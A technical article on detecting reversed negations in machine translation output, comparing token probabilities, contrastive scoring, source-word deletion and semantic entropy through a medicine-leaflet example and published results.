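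Averaging causes a separate problem, because one decisive token counts for little in a long sentence. If the reversed warning had 30 tokens instead of six, with the other 29 at 0.95, its mean surprisal would drop from 0.10 to 0.06 nats. A sentence with every token at 0.95 has a mean of 0.05, so the lower probability of "Take" would barely affect the score.

The later tokens don't correct for this, because the model computes each token's probability as if the earlier ones were right. After "Take this medicine with", "alcohol" is a natural next word. Ott and colleagues saw an extreme version when a model copied its source instead of translating it. The first copied word was very unlikely, but after about three words the model continued copying with near certainty.

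Averaging can hide a bad translation even when the model gave several of its words low probabilities. Fomicheva and colleagues describe two Estonian–English translations rated 62 and 1 out of 100. Their mean log-probabilities were −0.50 and −0.48, so the much worse translation scored slightly better. The very high probabilities of its common function words offset the low probabilities of its content words.

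A dropped "not" creates a third difficulty, because there is no wrong token to mark. Suppose the output is "You must take this medicine together with alcohol", where the source has "must not". Every word in the output also belongs in the correct translation, and the error is the missing "not" after "must". If "not" had a probability of 0.30 at that point, a tool that highlights doubtful words might highlight "take". The translator might then check only whether "take" is the right verb and miss the error.

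This also limits what the word-level results can show about reversals. In two of the three datasets used by Sarti and colleagues, the error labels come from corrections. A translator can correct this sentence just by inserting "not", which changes none of the tokens the system produced. A useful detector of dropped negations has to examine the alternative words the model did not output, or the untranslated source word.

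### Discounting harmless alternatives

Dinh and Niehues try to solve the synonym problem by adding a second output layer, the sigmoid head, to a trained model. The usual output layer makes the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1. The sigmoid head gives each token its own score between 0 and 1, so "begin" and "start" can both score close to 1. The original model still produces the translation, and the new layer only scores it.

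The sigmoid head learns from the same kind of training data as the original model. At each position, the token in the human translation is a correct example, and ten other tokens are wrong examples. To avoid using synonyms as wrong examples, the procedure skips any token to which the original model gives dominant probability. It finds these tokens by sorting the probabilities from high to low and looking for a drop of more than 30% of the preceding probability and more than 0.005 in absolute terms.

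Dinh and Niehues tested the method on translation. When Tower, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, scored its own English–German output, the method raised the correlation between Tower's scores and an automatic quality measure from 0.15 to 0.47. Tower also scored other systems' translations, which humans had rated. For biomedical text in seven translation directions, the average correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.10 to 0.33, compared with 0.20 for COMET Kiwi, a quality model trained on human ratings. For general text, the average rose from 0.06 to 0.22, but COMET Kiwi reached 0.38.

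These improvements in predicting general quality may not help detect reversals. The procedure treats an alternative as harmless based on its probability, not its meaning. Suppose the correct translation begins with "Do", but the model gives "Take" 0.50 and "Do" 0.45. The drop in probability is too small to separate the two, so the procedure does not use "Take" as a wrong example. An older method by the same researchers has a similar weakness. It gives each dominant token the total probability of all dominant tokens, which would raise the score of "Take" to 0.95. Both methods are designed to handle synonyms, but they could hide the fact that the model gave similar probabilities to opposite instructions.

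Claim-conditioned probability instead separates the alternatives by meaning. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* to find false statements in generated biographies. They distinguish doubt about what to mention next, about how to word it, and about the fact itself. Only the last suggests that a statement may be false, so they try to remove the other two from the score.

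To do this, they replace the chosen word with each of the model's ten most probable words at that position. A separate model for natural language inference then compares the new text with the original and decides whether the new text entails the original, contradicts it or does neither. If $E_t$ is the set of words whose texts entail the original, including the chosen word itself, and $C_t$ is the set whose texts contradict it, the score for the word is

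$$\mathrm{CCP}_t = \frac{\sum_{w \in E_t} p(w \mid y_{<t}, x)}{\sum_{w \in E_t} p(w \mid y_{<t}, x) + \sum_{w \in C_t} p(w \mid y_{<t}, x)}.$$

Alternatives that do neither drop out of the calculation. The uncertainty of a whole claim is 1 minus the product of its word scores.

In the leaflet example, an ideal version of this method would recognise that "Do", "Never" and "Avoid" begin opposite instructions. The score for "Take" would be 0.70/(0.70 + 0.30) = 0.70, and every other word would score 1 because none of its alternatives reverses the meaning. The uncertainty of the reversed sentence would be 0.30. For the storage instruction, "Keep" and "medication" would count as agreement, so the uncertainty would be close to zero. The method would therefore correctly rank the reversed sentence as more uncertain than the storage instruction.

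The method worked fairly well on biographies. It reached an AUROC of 0.78 on 100 human-labelled claims by Vicuna 13b, an open language model, compared with 0.67 for multiplied token probabilities and 0.69 for the highest token entropy. It scored between 0.58 and 0.71 on automatically labelled claims by four models writing in English, and beat multiplied probabilities for each model. It added 8% to the running time with the standard inference model and 3% with a smaller one.

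Fadeeva and colleagues didn't test their method on translation, and the published version would probably miss many reversals. It compares texts only up to the word being scored. At the start of the leaflet sentence, it would compare "Do" with "Take", leaving out the "not take" that follows "Do". It also treats function words, such as "with" and "not", as completely certain. That raised the AUROC by 0.03 on biographies, where names and dates matter most, but changing "without" to "with" can reverse an instruction.

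A version for translation should therefore score function words too. It should also let the model complete each likely alternative before comparing its meaning with that of the output. For example, the model might complete "Do" as "Do not take this medicine with alcohol", which the inference model could identify as the opposite of the output. This takes more computation because every alternative needs its own completion, but a builder could skip words with very low probability. The method resembles semantic entropy, which samples whole translations and groups them by meaning, but it starts each alternative at a chosen point in the sentence.

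The method would also flag other contradictions, such as uncertainty between 50 and 500 milligrams, which is useful in a medicine leaflet. But a test on reversals alone would count these flags as false alarms unless the labels distinguish the two kinds of error.

### Comparing a translation with its opposite

Contrastive scoring asks the model directly how probable the opposite translation is. A program takes the output $y$, creates a twin $\bar{y}$ with the polarity flipped, and has the model compute the probability of both. The margin between them is

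$$m = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(\bar{y} \mid x).$$

Words that the two versions share mostly cancel out, so synonyms elsewhere in the sentence have little effect, and neither does sentence length.

In the example, the twin of the reversed sentence is "Do not take this medicine with alcohol." Its first word has a probability of 0.20. Suppose "not" and "take" each have 0.95, and the remaining words have the same probabilities as before. The margin is $\ln 0.70 - \ln(0.20 \times 0.95 \times 0.95)$, or about 1.4 nats, so the output is only about four times as probable as its opposite. For the storage instruction, suppose "Do" has a probability of 0.001, "not" has 0.95, and "store" still has 0.45. The margin is about 7 nats, so the output is about a thousand times as probable as "Do not store the medicine in a cool place."

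Researchers have made this comparison on translation, mostly to evaluate models rather than to flag errors. *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* (Sennrich, 2016) introduced LingEval97 for this purpose, and Tang and colleagues used the same collection. A model passes a test if it gives the correct human translation a higher probability than the edited copy. The table shows the results on reversed polarity for the top-ranked English–German system from WMT 2016.

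| Change to the correct German | Number of pairs | Correct version more probable |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "nicht" | 2,919 | 93.6% |
| Replace "kein" with "ein" | 538 | 92.0% |
| Remove "un-" | 586 | 88.4% |
| Insert "nicht" | 1,297 | 97.1% |
| Replace "ein" with "kein" | 10,219 | 99.7% |
| Add "un-" | 11,244 | 98.0% |

Here too, the system made more errors on deletions than on insertions. With "nicht" deleted, it gave the reversed version the higher probability in about 190 of the 2,919 pairs. Sennrich estimates that people could choose correctly in at least 98.5% of the deletions and 99.9% of the insertions. Tang and colleagues later tested a Transformer, the type of network behind most current translation models, on the same six groups, and its accuracy ranged from 93.2% to 99.8%. On their own English–Chinese pairs, their model was right for 92.1% of deletions and 99.0% of insertions.

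These figures show that translation models usually give the higher probability to the version with the right polarity, and do so least reliably when the wrong version drops a negation. They don't show how well the margin between the two probabilities would flag reversed meaning, because each test records only which version scored higher. The tests also start from a translation known to be correct, while in practice the translation being checked may be wrong.

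Human translations can also make the test misleading. In one of Sennrich's verb-agreement examples, the German reference begins with the object. The average surprisal per symbol was 0.551 for the reference and 0.507 for the version with an error, so the model failed the test. But its own translation was correct, used the more common word order and had an average of 0.046. The test compared two sentences that the model was unlikely to write. *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2021) therefore recommends building the pairs from machine-generated text. An alarm does this automatically, because one sentence in each pair is the system's own output.

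A small margin is a more specific signal than a low token probability because it means the model gives similar probabilities to opposite statements. But it doesn't show which statement is right. A correct translation, such as "Do not take this medicine with alcohol", would also be flagged if the same model had produced it by a narrow margin. A small margin is therefore a reason to ask a human translator, and automatically replacing the output with the opposite statement would be unsafe. A large margin means only that the model gives its output a much higher probability than the opposite statement.

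Creating the twin is harder than computing the margin. A program can delete or insert "not", but antonyms, swapped roles and reversed comparisons each need their own rules or a language model to write the opposite. Some sentences need several twins, one for each way they could be reversed. Each opposite can also be worded in several ways. In the leaflet example, "Do not take" has only part of the 0.30 probability for correct translations, so the margin understates the doubt. Summing the probabilities of a few wordings would reduce this error.

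### Deleting words from the source

A dropped "not" is easier to locate in the source, where the word still exists. *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2022) keeps the translation fixed and deletes parts of the source. A translation model then computes the translation's probability given the full source and given the shortened one. According to *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), the method reports a phrase as missing from the translation if deleting it from the source raises that probability. Running the same check from the translation back to the source finds words that the translation has added.

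For the leaflet, the program would delete "nicht" from the German sentence. The model gave "Take" a probability of 0.70 with "nicht" in the source, and this might rise to 0.98 without it, because "Take" would then be the obvious first word. The program would then report "nicht" as untranslated, so the human translator would know where to look. If the translation had been correct, deleting "nicht" would have made "Do not take" much less probable, and the program would not have reported an error. The method should also accept a negation expressed with a prefix, as in "unwilling", because it doesn't look for any particular word in the translation.

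Vamvas and Sennrich tested this method on translation and found it about as accurate as a detector trained specifically for the task. Their test covers omissions and additions of all kinds, so it doesn't measure how often the method catches a lost negation. The method also isn't suited to antonym errors like the one in the Lithuanian court report, where the system translated a word as its opposite.

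The method works only if deleting the word changes the scoring model's probabilities. If "Take" has a probability of 0.98 with or without "nicht" in the source, the comparison gives no signal. The scoring model can be a different translation model from the one that produced the translation, and its probabilities may change when "nicht" is deleted even if the first model's did not.

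## Sampling several translations and comparing their meanings

In the leaflet example, the model gave 30% of the probability at the first word to translations that mean the opposite of its output. Sampling several translations can reveal this uncertainty. If the software picks each token at random according to its probability, instead of searching for the most probable translation, the German warning will sometimes come out as a recommendation. Semantic entropy measures how much the sampled translations differ in meaning. It requires an equivalence test, which decides whether two translations mean the same thing, but unlike contrastive scoring, it doesn't require anyone to write the opposite sentence.

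### How semantic entropy works

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* for models that answer questions. For translation, the software would first draw $M$ samples $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(M)}$ for one source sentence $x$. An entailment model, like the one used in claim-conditioned probability, would then compare them. Two samples go into the same group only if each entails the other. Entailment in one direction isn't enough, because "Take two tablets at night" entails "Take two tablets", which omits the time. To save computation, the software compares each new sample with the existing groups and starts a new group if none matches.

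The probability of a group $C_k$ is its share of the total probability of the samples:

$$p(C_k \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, y^{(i)} \in C_k} p(y^{(i)} \mid x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y^{(i)} \mid x)}.$$

Semantic entropy is the entropy of these shares:

$$H_{\mathrm{sem}} = -\sum_{k} p(C_k \mid x)\,\ln p(C_k \mid x).$$

It is 0 when all the samples share one meaning. It reaches its maximum, $\ln M$, when every sample forms its own group and all are equally probable.

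Many commercial services don't report token probabilities. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore also considered a discrete version, which replaces $p(C_k \mid x)$ with the fraction of samples in the group. They targeted "confabulations", wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning another run may give a different answer. They tested the method on questions about general knowledge, medicine and simple arithmetic, and on longer texts. According to a review of medical uses, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the method detected errors better than token-level confidence did. Neither of the two original studies included translation.

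### Ten translations of the leaflet

Suppose a developer draws ten translations of the leaflet sentence and uses the discrete version. Seven say to take the medicine with alcohol and three say not to. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.61 \text{ nats}.$$

The maximum for two groups is 0.69, so this value is high, and with a threshold of 0.5 the segment would go to a human translator. The three warnings can be worded differently, as "Do not take", "Never take" and "Avoid taking", without changing the result.

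The entropy depends on the equivalence test. If the test puts the ten translations in one group because they share nearly all their words, the entropy is 0 and the reversal is not flagged. The test can also be too strict. If ten correct translations of the storage instruction begin four times with "Store", three times with "Keep" and three times with "Place", a test that treats these as three meanings gives an entropy of 1.09 nats, well above the value for the dangerous sentence.

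| Ten samples | Accurate test | Test that misses negation | Test that separates synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 "Take…", 3 "Do not take…" | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 4 "Store…", 3 "Keep…", 3 "Place…" | 0 | 0 | 1.09 |

Even with an accurate test, the score does not depend on which translation the system releases. The human translator should therefore see one translation from each group, because the larger group may be the wrong one, as it is here.

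### Why similarity scores miss a "not"

Researchers have proposed many variants of semantic entropy. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) divides each into a comparison step and an aggregation step. The comparison step fills a table $S$ with a score for every pair of samples, and the aggregation step turns the table into one number, $U = F(S)$. Most earlier work changed the aggregation step and used an entailment model or a sentence encoder, built for another purpose, for the comparison.

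A sentence encoder turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated texts. Hoche and colleagues took 1,000 correct answers to questions and had a language model replace the key fact in each, keeping the rest of the wording. For example, the model changed "Charles Darwin" to "Alfred Wallace" in "The Origin of Species was written by Charles Darwin". Each altered answer contradicts the original, but the mean cosine similarity between the two was 0.91.

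The same encoder gave an average score of only 0.36 to pairs such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris", which are both correct answers to the same question. A developer could set a strict cutoff if equivalent answers scored above the other pairs' high average, but these scored below it, so no single cutoff can handle both kinds of pair well.

Those pairs differ in a fact. For negation, *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with SONAR, a multilingual encoder. It compares two long sentences about research grants, one with "may" and the other with "may very well". Their similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. This is only one example, but a dropped "not" also tends to be one small change in a long sentence.

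*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes the problem to a notion of similarity based mainly on topic, under which "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" are similar because both are about the colour of a horse. Antonyms cause similar trouble (*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, 2025), so an encoder may also fail to separate "gets worse" from "gets better". *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (2026) finds this kind of gap in 2026 models too. Their similarity scores still largely leave out emotional tone, although a simple linear classifier can recover it from the embeddings.

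The word "not" may likewise change an embedding, but too little to affect the similarity much. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured this in an encoder that matches images with text. Adding "not" moved the text embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. If both embeddings have length 1, a move of 0.31 still leaves a cosine similarity of $1 - 0.31^2/2$, or about 0.95.

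Language models also represent negation in a way that carries over between languages. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues used only English sentences to compute a negation direction in each model's internal states. Adding or subtracting this direction inserted or removed negation in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian in at least 85% of cases. A method for comparing translations that gave more weight to this direction might therefore work in several languages, though Nguyen and colleagues didn't build one.

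### Entailment models and negation

An entailment model looks better suited because it is trained partly on pairs labelled as contradictions. The evidence on negation is discouraging but old. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) tested GPT-3 and similar models on three entailment datasets built around negation. Larger models did hardly any better, and in many cases the largest did worse. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021) gave a smaller model extra training on negation. The extra training clearly helped on negated pairs from the dataset with the least training data, but helped only slightly on those from two much larger datasets.

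Today's large language models are far stronger, so these results are weak evidence of how they would perform. But semantic entropy often relies on a small entailment model to save computation. Hoche and colleagues, for example, ran standard semantic entropy with a DeBERTa model trained on MNLI, a collection of English sentence pairs. Developers should test such a model on negated pairs before relying on it.

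Hoche and colleagues found a different weakness when they paired the shortest correct answer to each question with the longest, such as "Charles Darwin" with a full sentence that also gives the year of publication. Both answers in a pair give the requested fact, but the mean similarity under the entailment model was 0.29, because the short answer doesn't entail the extra detail in the long one. This should cause less trouble in translation, where every sample is supposed to convey the whole source. If one sample does leave out a detail, its meaning differs from that of the others but isn't reversed.

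To find only reversals, the developer can put two translations in different groups only when the entailment model labels them a contradiction. "Store in a cool place" and "Keep somewhere cool" would then stay together even if the model detected a slight difference between them. But a vague translation such as "Be careful with alcohol" contradicts neither "Take this medicine with alcohol" nor its opposite, so it could join either group. Counting contradictory pairs directly is safer, because a vague sample could otherwise link two opposite translations.

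The equivalence test must also work in the target language, so a test trained on English pairs is no help to a system that translates into Finnish. *Disparities In Negation Understanding Across Languages In Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows one way to build a multilingual check, extending an English negation test for image-text encoders to seven languages, including Greek, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. But Google Translate produced the new versions, and native speakers checked only 30 examples per language. A test for translation needs more checking, because a negation lost while building the test would make its labels wrong.

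### Training a better comparison

Hoche and colleagues trained their own encoder to fix these problems. They sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 3,160 questions, and another language model marked the answers right or wrong. Of these questions, 1,720 received at least two correct answers and one incorrect one. Training moved the embeddings of two correct answers closer together and pushed the incorrect one away. The encoder reads the question along with each answer, so it can learn which part of the answer matters.

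After training, the mean similarity of the contradictory pairs dropped from 0.91 to 0.45. The short and long answers that had scored 0.29 with the entailment model now scored 0.80. Hoche and colleagues then used the new encoder in existing uncertainty scores, without changing the aggregation. The table gives the mean AUROC for detecting wrong answers across 18 combinations of six models and six datasets.

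| Aggregation | Usual comparison | Trained comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Kernel language entropy, which keeps graded similarities | 0.682 | 0.756 |
| Entropy computed from cosine similarities | 0.679 | 0.759 |

The best score rose from 0.68 to 0.76. Hoche and colleagues conclude that the comparison limits these methods more than the aggregation does. Their results support this, but the aggregation still matters. With the trained comparison, the scores that keep graded similarities still performed about 0.03 better than those that sort the answers into groups.

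The gain also depends on the baseline score. Hoche and colleagues set no limit on answer length. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) asked for answers as brief as possible, and ordinary semantic entropy averaged between 0.78 and 0.82 for its six models. The comparison is loose because the models and most of the questions differ, but it fits the finding that entailment models struggle with answers of unequal length.

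All these figures come from question answering, and half of the combinations involve questions about images. The wrong answers include errors of every kind, so the figures don't measure how often the trained encoder would separate "Take" from "Do not take".

Hoche and colleagues' comparison of training examples is the part of their work most useful for translation. They kept the encoder and questions the same and varied the negative examples, which are the answers that training pushes away. The mean AUROC was 0.679 without any training and 0.650 after training with no negative examples. It rose to 0.705 when the negatives were answers to other questions, and to 0.759 when they were wrong answers to the same question. An encoder can tell answers to different questions apart by topic alone, but to separate two answers to the same question, it has to learn which words change the answer.

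The equivalent for translation is a triple of a correct translation, a harmless edit of it and a reversal, as in the test set described earlier. A developer could make more triples from other source sentences and train an encoder on them. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists swapped roles and changes in what a "not" applies to among the edits that a strict test should reject. According to its title, such training makes an encoder worse at general search, but that needn't matter if the developer keeps a separate encoder for the alarm.

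### Evidence from translation

Mo, Lu and colleagues measured semantic entropy on Chinese–English translation in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*. They found that existing entailment models worked poorly on their samples, which often differed only slightly, as in "Fully enclosed space" and "All enclosed space". GPT-4.1 was more reliable but too expensive to run on every pair, so they used it to label 200,000 pairs as equivalent or not, then trained an entailment model on those labels. This method is practical for developers, though the trained model will also reproduce GPT-4.1's mistakes.

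The study compared ambiguous Chinese sentences with unambiguous ones of similar form. In the table, "base" models were trained only to continue text, while "instruct" models were also trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Ambiguous | Unambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 1.61 | 1.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-14B base | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-14B instruct | 0.31 | 0.24 |
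| All 11 models pooled | 1.29 | 1.01 |

Ambiguous sentences had higher entropy for every model, so the measure responds to meaning. But entropy varied far more with the type of model than with ambiguity. If these values are in nats, an ordinary unambiguous sentence scores higher with either base model than the half-reversed leaflet sentence did in the example. A threshold chosen for one model therefore doesn't show what threshold to use for another. The study also doesn't test error detection, because both readings of an ambiguous sentence are valid.

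Some of the ambiguous sentences don't make clear who does what to whom. One can mean either that the old man received help or that he gave it. He received help in all 50 samples from Qwen2.5-14B instruct and gave it in all 50 from Qwen3-14B instruct. The entropy for this sentence is zero for each model, but 0.69 nats when their samples are pooled. Sampling from two different models could therefore expose a reversal that sampling from either one alone would miss.

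Pooling the models' translations doesn't always help. Another sentence can mean either "It protects the weak" or "It's the weak that protect it", and none of the eight models in this comparison produced the second reading. If a writer meant the second, the samples would all have the same wrong meaning.

Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman tested whether such scores predict translation quality. They had Phi-3-mini, a small language model, translate German and French sentences from the 2014 WMT contest into English, and drew ten samples for each sentence. They argue that semantic entropy becomes uninformative for longer outputs, because nearly every sample ends up in its own group. With ten groups of one sample each, the discrete version is always $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, whether the samples differ by one word or completely.

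Their alternative skips the grouping. With $f(y^{(i)}, y^{(j)})$ as the similarity of two samples and $\tau$ as a scale factor, usually 1, the score is

$$U = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln \sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp\!\left(\frac{f(y^{(i)}, y^{(j)})}{\tau}\right).$$

The uncertainty score is higher when the samples are less similar. The table shows each score's prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much average quality improves as one discards the most uncertain translations. A ratio of 0 means the improvement is no better than from discarding at random, and 1 means it matches discarding the worst translations first. The two columns use different automatic quality measures, both of which compare a translation with a human reference.

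| Score | Quality by ROUGE-L | Quality by BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Average word overlap between samples | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Pairwise similarity, using the formula above | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy did worse here than a score that ignores meaning. For $f$, word overlap (0.63 in the first column) worked at least as well as a sentence encoder (0.62) and slightly better than an entailment model (0.60).

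That is a poor reason to use word overlap for reversals. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share. "You must not take this medicine together with alcohol" scores 0.94 against the same sentence without "not", but only 0.67 against the paraphrase "Never take this medicine with alcohol". The reversal would therefore count as a closer match than the paraphrase. The test also used ROUGE-L to measure quality, so a dropped "not" would barely count as an error.

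Suppose seven samples are "You must take this medicine together with alcohol" and three are "You must not…". If $f$ is 1 for sentences with the same meaning and 0 for opposites, the new score is 0.32 higher than for ten identical samples. With ROUGE-L as $f$, it is only 0.02 higher.

### Drawing the samples

The rarer an opposite translation is, the more samples it usually takes to find one. If each sample has probability $q$ of meaning the opposite of the released translation, the chance that at least one of $M$ samples does is $1-(1-q)^M$.

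| Probability of the opposite meaning | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 39% |

Ten samples are usually enough for the leaflet example, but not for a model that gives the correct meaning a probability of only 5%. In one question-answering test, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman found that at low temperatures their score stopped improving after about ten samples. That test covered ordinary errors, and rare opposites may need more samples. Contrastive scoring has an advantage here because it can compute the probability of an opposite, however small, without having to sample it.

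Small samples also bias the entropy estimate. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) show that ten samples give too low a value on average because they miss some possible meanings. They use a correction from ecology, where species counts have the same problem. It estimates coverage, the total probability of the meanings already sampled, as $1 - f_1/M$, where $f_1$ is the number of the $M$ samples whose meaning occurs only once.

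Suppose nine sampled translations are "Take" and one is "Do not take". The coverage is 0.9, and a standard correction based on it raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.53 nats. McCabe and colleagues' refined version of the correction brought the entropy estimate closer to the value from 100 samples for all 20 combinations of model and question-answering dataset. But if all ten translations are "Take", no meaning occurs only once, and the standard correction leaves the entropy at 0.

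Temperature controls how random the sampling is. Dividing the model's raw scores by a temperature $T$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that they sum to 1. If the choice is between "Take" at 0.70 and "Do" at 0.30, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.84 and 0.16, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.60 and 0.40. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman found that both 0.5 and 2 gave worse results than values in between. A temperature of 1 keeps the model's own probabilities and is the usual choice.

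Top-p sampling, another common setting, can hide reversals completely. At 0.9, the software samples only from the most probable tokens, taking just enough of them for their total probability to exceed 0.9. If "Take" has a probability of 0.92 and "Do" has 0.08, "Take" is the only candidate, and no number of samples will produce the warning. Hoche and colleagues used this setting. A developer looking for reversals should turn it off, along with any limit on the number of candidate tokens, although a few more samples will then be garbled.

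One could instead force the samples to differ. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi, 2025) studied a method that starts a separate output from each of the most probable first tokens. The method produced a wider range of meanings in tests on question answering, summaries and code. In the leaflet example, it would find "Do not take" even if "Do" had a probability of only 0.01. However, the number of outputs with each meaning would no longer reflect that meaning's probability, so each output would need a weight. The method would also miss a reversal later in the sentence.

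Sampling takes much more computation than reading token probabilities, because each sample is another full translation and the samples must then be compared. Testing every pair among 20 samples in both directions takes 380 runs of an entailment model, while an encoder takes 20, one per sample. Hoche and colleagues measured 1.1 to 1.2 seconds per question for the entailment model and 0.03 to 0.04 seconds for their encoder. Removing exact duplicates first saves time with either method, especially for instruct models, which often produce duplicates.

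Another option is to compare only the released translation with each sample and record the share of samples that contradict it. This takes less computation because it needs only one comparison per sample. It also lets researchers test the method on translations whose meaning they have deliberately reversed.

### Long segments

A reversed clause can be hard to detect in a long segment for two reasons. With strict grouping, harmless differences elsewhere may put every sample in its own group, so the entropy is near its maximum with or without the reversal. With a graded similarity score, agreement on the rest of the segment outweighs the one clause that differs, as in the SONAR example.

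Comparing the samples clause by clause avoids both problems. For example, ten sampled translations of "Take one tablet in the morning, swallow it with water, and do not drink alcohol" might all be worded differently, and three of them might drop the "not".

| Part compared | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Whole segment, with a strict test | 2.30 |
| "Take one tablet in the morning" | 0 |
| "swallow it with water" | 0 |
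| "do not drink alcohol" | 0.61 |

The segment's score should be the highest of its clause scores. The average here is only 0.20 and would shrink with each additional harmless clause. The human translator can also use the clause scores to see where to look. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman suggest a similar approach for outputs of several sentences, but with a combined score, and they leave it for future work.

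When the software splits a sample, it has to keep words that depend on each other in the same unit. "Do not take these tablets if you have a fever" must remain one unit, because "Do not take these tablets" and "you have a fever" could both match across samples even if "if" had become "unless" in one of them. Samples may also order clauses differently or merge two into one, so the software has to match clauses by content before comparing them.

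More comparisons also mean more chances of a false alarm. If the test wrongly flags 2% of harmless clauses, and these errors are independent, it will flag about 10% of harmless five-clause segments. The developer should therefore choose the threshold using whole segments of realistic length rather than single clauses.

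## Errors the model makes with confidence

Comparing samples reveals a reversal only if at least one sample differs in meaning from the others. If all ten translations of the German warning read "Take this medicine with alcohol", the semantic entropy is 0, just as it is for ten correct translations.

A model can produce ten samples with the same reversed meaning and still give the correct meaning some probability. At 95% confidence, ten matching samples are compatible with a total probability of up to 26% for other meanings. This limit drops to about 6% with 50 samples and 1% with 300. A developer can therefore expose some of these reversals by drawing more samples, or by computing the probability of the opposite translation directly, as in contrastive scoring.

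The rest are confident errors, which are wrong outputs that the model gives a high probability and repeats when sampled again.

### Why the scores stay low

As noted earlier, a model on which "nicht" has no effect computes the same probabilities for the warning, $x_1$, as for a recommendation without "nicht", $x_2$. Any score based only on the model's output distribution has the form

$$U(x) = F\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

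Since $p(\cdot \mid x_1) = p(\cdot \mid x_2)$, the two scores are equal for any $F$, so any threshold will flag both translations or neither. But "Take this medicine with alcohol" is wrong for $x_1$ and right for $x_2$, so one of the two decisions is wrong. This applies to surprisal, token entropy, semantic entropy, claim-conditioned probability and the contrastive margin.

In practice, "nicht" will usually make the two scores differ slightly. This difference helps only if it is larger than the ordinary variation in scores among correct translations.

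Unanimous errors are common in question answering. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked two language models factual questions several times each. When all the answers to a question had the same meaning, they were wrong between 14% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the questions.

The share should be much lower in translation, because the source contains the information and the model doesn't have to recall it. But Tang et al. and Nguyen et al. each checked only one translation per sentence, so their error rates don't show how many reversals would reappear in every sample.

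### What could produce a confident reversal

Several causes are plausible, but the evidence for them varies. Apart from the idiom, the examples in the table are invented.

| Possible cause | Example | Evidence in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Misread scope of a negation | "It was not because of the rash that he stopped the tablets" becomes "Because of the rash, he did not stop the tablets" | Observed, but rare |
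| Double negative | "Nicht ungefährlich" ("not harmless") becomes "harmless" | Plausible, not measured |
| Idiom | A Chinese idiom for groaning without being ill loses "without" | Observed |
| Faulty or loosely matched training pairs | The training data often has a negation on only one side | Hypothesis |
| Source that contradicts expectation | "Do not take this tablet with water" becomes "Take this tablet with water" | Hypothesis |

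Tang and colleagues found that the models made scope errors, in which a negation is attached to the wrong words, in less than 1% of cases in each of the four translation directions. These errors had been a more serious problem for the older statistical systems.

The same researchers noticed the idioms while examining negations dropped in translation, mostly from Chinese into English. They suspected that the software was treating each idiom as one unit, so they split the idioms into separate characters and translated them again. This restored the negation in the idiom about groaning. In another, which means "neither tall nor short", the second "not" was still missing.

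They left double negatives for later work and named Italian, Spanish and Portuguese as languages to test. In these languages, two negative words can express a single negation, whereas the negatives in "nicht ungefährlich" cancel out. The Spanish "No tomé nada" means "I took nothing", so a model that cancelled out its two negative words would reverse the meaning.

The training-data explanation is more speculative. Many of Tang and colleagues' Chinese–English training pairs seemed to have a negation on only one side. Such pairs are often good translations. For example, a translator may express a negated Chinese phrase with a positive English one. But a model that sees many of these pairs may learn only a weak link between the Chinese "not" and the English one. It may then drop the negation without substituting a positive phrase. Tang and colleagues suggest filtering out such pairs, but didn't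 test this by training a model on filtered data.

The evidence that expectations cause reversals is only indirect. Tang and colleagues interpret the higher error rate on deleted negations than on inserted ones as a bias against negated sentences. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they disturbed the internal states of six models in random directions. The disturbances typically removed a negation in up to 8% of translations, depending on the model and language, but added none.

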